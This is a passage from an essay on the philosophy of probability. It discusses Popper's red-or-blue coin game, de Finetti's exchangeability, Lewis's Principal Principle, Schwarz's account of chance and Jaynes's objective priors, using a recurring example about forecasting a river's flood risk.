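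Gillies takes the objectivist side. In *The subjective theory* he gives two examples of probabilities that look objective. One is the probability of throwing a five with a die that has passed careful tests for balance. The other is the probability that an atom of a particular uranium isotope will disintegrate within a year, which anyone can calculate from figures in a physics textbook. Ramsey accepted that such cases call for an objective concept of probability alongside degree of belief. De Finetti thought degree of belief was enough, and used exchangeability to explain why some opinions look like facts.

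### The red-or-blue game

Gillies tests that explanation with a game that the philosopher Karl Popper devised in the 1950s. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, describes a gambler who wins or loses a shilling on each toss of a fair coin. The play is red if the gambler is in debt after the toss and blue otherwise. We can picture the gambler's balance as a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. Here is one possible start to a game:

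| Play | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | T | H | H | T | H | T | T | T |
| Counter | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Colour | red | blue | blue | blue | blue | blue | red | red |

Suppose an observer sees only the colours and judges them exchangeable, with a uniform mixing distribution. After five blues in eight plays, the observer gives blue a probability of 0.6 on the next play. But the counter is at −2, and the next toss will move it to −1 or −3, so the next play is certain to be red.

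Watching for longer does not solve the problem, because a counter that has wandered far from 0 can take a very long time to return. By the *arcsine law*, the probability that blue takes less than a share x of the plays in a long game is about (2/π) arcsin √x. For x = 0.1 this is 0.205, and the same holds for red, so one colour takes more than nine tenths of the plays in about 41 per cent of long games. Each colour takes between 45 and 55 per cent of the plays in only about 6 per cent of them. If there is a toss every second for a year, as Popper imagines, one colour will more likely than not take more than ten of the twelve months, although each colour has a probability close to 1/2 on any play late in the year.

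Popper then compares two gamblers after 100,000 reds and 10 blues, with blue on the last play. One follows the frequency and offers odds of about 10,000 to 1 on red. The other knows the rules and reasons that the counter must be at 0 or above, so blue has a probability of at least 1/2, and would gladly take the first gambler's bet.

In Popper's view, the first gambler has mistaken repeated observations for repeated experiments. The plays within a game depend on one another, and repeating the experiment would mean starting a new game. He adds that a subjectivist can't express this, because subjective independence means that one result is irrelevant to the next, while anyone who learns from frequencies treats results as relevant. This objection fails against de Finetti, because exchangeability doesn't require independence and so allows one result to be relevant to the next. Gillies's version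 of the argument doesn't need the objection. He concludes that exchangeability is safe to assume only where the trials are objectively independent, so anyone who relies on it also relies on a fact about the world. According to a short online summary, *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), he concludes more broadly that some probabilities are real and that statisticians can use frequencies to study them.

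### What the players know

A subjectivist can reply that nobody who knows the rules would judge the colours exchangeable. The record blue, blue, red has probability 1/8, because it requires heads, tails, tails. Blue, red, blue has the same colours in a different order, but it is impossible, because after the first blue the counter is at 1 and a single toss can't take it below 0. A player who knows this will judge the coin tosses exchangeable and work out the probabilities of the colours from them.

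A player who doesn't know the rules may well forecast 0.6, but Gillies's condition is of little help to them, because they can find out whether the plays are independent only by studying the colours and asking how the game works. A subjectivist would do both anyway. Studying the colours usually helps. In 1,000 plays the colour changes about 25 times on average, whereas in a shuffled record with equal numbers of red and blue it would change about 500 times. A player who notices the runs can sort the plays by the previous colour, as Markov exchangeability allows, and forecast much better. This method is still not quite right, because a change becomes less likely the longer a colour has lasted. In about 4 per cent of games of this length only one colour appears, so studying the record would not reveal the counter.

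Gillies's conclusion also seems too strong. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are not independent, yet it is safe to judge them exchangeable. Popper concedes in a footnote that projecting the frequency works for the series 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., although its terms are not independent. An objectivist could require only that the objective probability of a record not depend on the order of its outcomes, but this weaker condition is exchangeability applied to chances instead of beliefs.

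The rules of the game are facts, and a player can be wrong about them. De Finetti could accept this, just as he accepted that the contents of an urn are facts. But he would reject the claim that the coin's tosses are objectively independent, each with probability 1/2. In his 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he wrote that such notions are "virtually impossible to define or explain" for individual events in frequentist terms. Popper had also given up on frequencies by then, and took these probabilities to be *propensities*, physical tendencies of a whole experimental arrangement. The game can't settle this disagreement, because its description assumes the coin is fair, and the two sides differ over what makes a coin fair.

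### Unknown probabilities and unknown urns

De Finetti offered the representation theorem as a replacement for what he called the "nebulous and unsatisfactory" idea of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, objects that independence is perfectly clear on de Finetti's own terms, since de Finetti had explained elsewhere that for a subjectivist it means "devoid of influence on my opinion". If either idea is nebulous, it must be the unknown probability. Yet de Finetti was content to speak of an urn with an unknown composition, and Hintikka suggests that the only difference is that somebody can check what is in the urn.

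If that is the difference, it is a problem for the theorem too. The mixing distribution concerns θ, which in an endless series is a limiting frequency that nobody can check either. De Finetti could answer that a very long but finite run would do, since somebody could count it. That answer works for a coin but not for a changing river. People could in principle count the floods in the next ten thousand years, but that total is not what the town means by its present risk. The risk stays nearly constant only over periods too short to measure it.

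Hintikka also doubts that exchangeability is enough to describe learning from experience. He finds it "somewhat unclear" which opinions represent rational learning and which do not. Someone certain that a coin is fair has an exchangeable opinion but learns nothing from any number of tosses. Hintikka credits de Finetti, however, with showing what it would mean to bet on a general law, an idea Ian Hacking had thought made no sense. In the simplest case, a person who puts some weight on θ = 1 gives a positive probability to all future trials being successes.

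### Coherent but absurd opinions

Critics more often complain that de Finetti demands too little of people. After 10 floods in a century, a resident can coherently give a flood next year a probability of 0.82, or 0.999 for no reason. The philosopher Alan Hájek writes that subjectivism of this kind allows states of mind "that we would normally call crazy". The statistician R. A. Fisher thought probabilities that measured "merely psychological tendencies" were useless to science.

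Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, quotes both critics and argues that the common reading confuses what a probability is with how a person should arrive at it. For de Finetti, a probability was always an opinion, but it was also an instrument for coping with uncertainty, so he expected people to reason carefully from all their evidence. That included imagining how things might go, allowing for possibilities they might have missed, comparing the case with others, and asking why other people judged it differently. He warned against choosing a number arbitrarily just because probabilities are subjective. He also warned against applying a standard procedure mechanically to avoid the effort of reasoning. A resident does this by putting 10 floods in 100 years into the rule of succession without asking about the dam.

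Berkovitz also draws on late lectures in which de Finetti separated two ways of responding to new information. A person can keep the same opinion and update it by Bayes's theorem, or can revise the opinion itself. De Finetti thought that people do both, and said, "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!" This is less strict than his 1937 position, when he denied that experience corrects an opinion. It allows a resident who judged the river's years exchangeable to revise that judgment after hearing about the logging.

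Berkovitz answers the charge that de Finetti thought any opinion as good as another, but gives no rule for choosing between careful opinions. As Berkovitz acknowledges, coherence is still the only universal requirement. Two people can follow all of de Finetti's advice and still reach different forecasts. We can't compare the forecasts' usefulness in time to choose between them, because a quadratic penalty measures how good a forecast was only after the event. Somebody also has to judge whether a forecaster's past penalties are relevant to the next trial. If the process has changed, the forecaster with the best score so far may be the one relying most on conditions that no longer hold.

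### Tying belief to chance

David Lewis accepted both degrees of belief and objective chances, and in 1980 he proposed the *Principal Principle* to connect them. Roughly, someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.7, and who has no inside information about how the coin will land, should believe in heads to degree 0.7. Someone who is unsure of the chance should believe in heads to a degree equal to the average of the possible chances, weighted by how credible each one is.

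With chances of this kind, the town's assumption is factual. If the chance of a flood has risen to 0.2, a resident who is sure that it is still 0.1 is mistaken. But Lewis's principle does not give the resident a way to find this out. In the example with five blocks of 20 trials, suppose someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be following a trend that will take it to 0.7 in the sixth block or a cycle that will return it to 0.2. The record fits both equally well, so the principle yields a forecast of 0.45. Someone who does not believe in chances, but gives equal weight to the two corresponding opinions, also forecasts 0.45. If the sixth block opens with a success, both people raise their forecasts to 0.59.

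In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) argues that people who treat chance as a basic physical quantity cannot explain how they learn about even a constant chance. He imagines God creating a world by turning a dial to set the chance of heads and then deciding separately how each toss lands. Every setting except 0 and 1 is compatible with every series of results, so it is a mystery why the results should be evidence of where the dial is set. Drift makes this learning even harder to explain, because God could turn the dial between tosses. Even someone who knew all the earlier settings would need a further assumption about how the dial moves to infer the next one.

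In Lewis's later account, chance depends on the whole history of the world, so it is not basic in this way. The chances are those given by the laws that best summarise that history, balancing simplicity against fit. A claim that the chance of a flood is rising is therefore true or false, but its truth depends partly on floods that have not happened yet.

Schwarz points out another difficulty, which this account shares with frequency theories. Suppose a coin is only ever tossed ten times, and the chance of heads is the frequency of heads in those tosses. If the chance is 1/2 and the first five tosses land heads, the rest must all land tails. The tosses are therefore not independent given the chance, although the usual method of learning about chances assumes they are.

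### One right answer, or a useful fiction

E. T. Jaynes did not assume that events have chances, but he still thought that people with the same information should ideally agree. On this view, if two residents disagree about next year's flood, either they have different information or one of them has made a mistake.

However, it is hard to say which forecast a given body of information requires. Suppose someone knows only the results of the five blocks. If they start by treating every possible sequence of 101 results as equally probable, the record does not change their forecast, which stays at 0.50. If they start by treating every total as equally probable, and all orderings with the same total as equally probable, their forecast is 0.40. Each is a natural way to express ignorance, and neither allows for drift. A follower of Jaynes can answer that real problems come with more information,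 such as knowing that a machine's cutting tool is wearing out. That is a fair answer, but it means that the ideal gives the least guidance when people know least about how a process is changing.

David Spiegelhalter's 2024 essay recommends acting as if probabilities existed, but it calls any numerical probability "a construction based on personal or collective judgements and (often doubtful) assumptions", as quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025). In most circumstances, he thinks, it is not even an estimate of some true quantity. He still considers some assumptions better than others. In an example quoted in FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, he would feel more justified in giving a coin a 50–50 chance if he had examined it and seen it bounce chaotically on a hard surface than if a shady character had given it a few lazy turns.

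On Spiegelhalter's view, engineers can talk about "the" probability of a flood, and even say that it has increased, as long as they are open about their assumptions. When a series is exchangeable, they can safely act as if it had one fixed, unknown probability, because the representation theorem guarantees the same forecasts either way. When a process drifts, they can act as if the probability changes in many different ways, such as a steady rise, a cycle or a sudden jump, and these assumptions lead to different flood wall designs.

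### Chance as a symmetry in belief

Schwarz wants to preserve ordinary talk about chance without treating chances as part of the world. On his proposal, people who say that a coin is biased towards heads are expressing a pattern in their beliefs about the results, not describing their own minds or a hidden property of the coin. They expect more heads than tails, and finding out how a few tosses landed would hardly change that. The pattern depends on a symmetry such as exchangeability, and having beliefs about the coin's chance just means having beliefs about its results that have this symmetry.

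He then extends these beliefs to cover mixed statements, such as "the coin is biased towards heads and will land heads at least once in the next three tosses". Within the extended beliefs, chances behave much as a realist would expect. People can think that they may be wrong about a chance, and that the chance would be the same even if everyone believed otherwise.

This helps with an objection to a similar view. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) argues that people can reason about chances without assuming that any exist, though it does not rule them out. In the discussion below the essay, Herrmann accepts that quantum mechanics is some evidence for real chances. One commenter objected that people sensibly say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", which would be a contradiction if a probability were only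 the speaker's degree of belief. Schwarz can avoid the contradiction by reading "it was actually high" as a statement about chance.

Some disagreements are harder to accommodate. Suppose two scientists have seen the same data, and one puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. Schwarz wants to say that the second is objectively wrong, so he suggests a version of his account in which only certain initial opinions are rational. This brings him close to Jaynes, and he too has to say which opinions those are. He doubts that they are exchangeable. One candidate he finds attractive is a scheme by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which favours sequences that a short computer program can produce. The scheme has very few symmetries, and no computer can calculate it exactly.

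Schwarz therefore looks for the source of the symmetries in the limits of human memory. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, far too many for anyone to store a probability for each. A beta distribution needs only two numbers, and each toss adds 1 to one of them. He conjectures, without offering experimental evidence, that the brain stores its expectations in roughly this form and that this is why chances seem real.

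On Schwarz's account, people who say that the chance of a flood is drifting express a more complicated pattern, in which dates matter only through some formula, such as one that makes the log-odds change linearly with time. If the conjecture about memory is right, people may believe in steady trends and regular cycles partly because these are easy to store in memory, but that is no reason to expect a river to follow them.

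### Where the forecasts differ

The Italian philosopher Giovanni Vailati, whom de Finetti admired, held that two assertions mean the same thing if nobody can name an experience that would make one true and not the other. Suppes quotes the passage in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*. By this test, the two people who forecast 0.45 for the sixth block disagree only about how to describe their forecast. They will make the same bets for as long as the series continues, although one believes in chances and the other doesn't.

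Suppes adds an example from physics, the path of an idealised billiard ball on a table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss proved in 1991 that for some processes, a deterministic model and a random one fit any number of observations equally well if the measurements always have some minimum error. Such observations could never show whether the process involves chance.

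The dispute affects forecasts when one side rules out an opinion that another allows. The resident whose mixing distribution is Beta(810, 90) gives a flood next year a probability of 0.82. De Finetti would call this coherent, though on Berkovitz's reading he would also ask for the resident's reasons. Jaynes would call it a mistake unless the resident had special information, and so would Schwarz in the stricter version of his account. Lewis's principle does not rule it out, because the resident may have been almost certain from the start that the chance was about 0.9.

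None of these views determines whether the probability of a flood in year 11 should be about 0.1 or, allowing for silt, about 0.2. Whether silt has raised the river bed is a matter of fact that surveyors can check. If the bed has not risen, the resident will have to abandon the trend or find another cause for it. The objectivist is therefore right that some of the assumptions people add to a record can be false, and that people should check them where they can. But a survey measures only the silt that has already settled. To use it for next year, the resident must still judge that silt will keep arriving at about the same rate.
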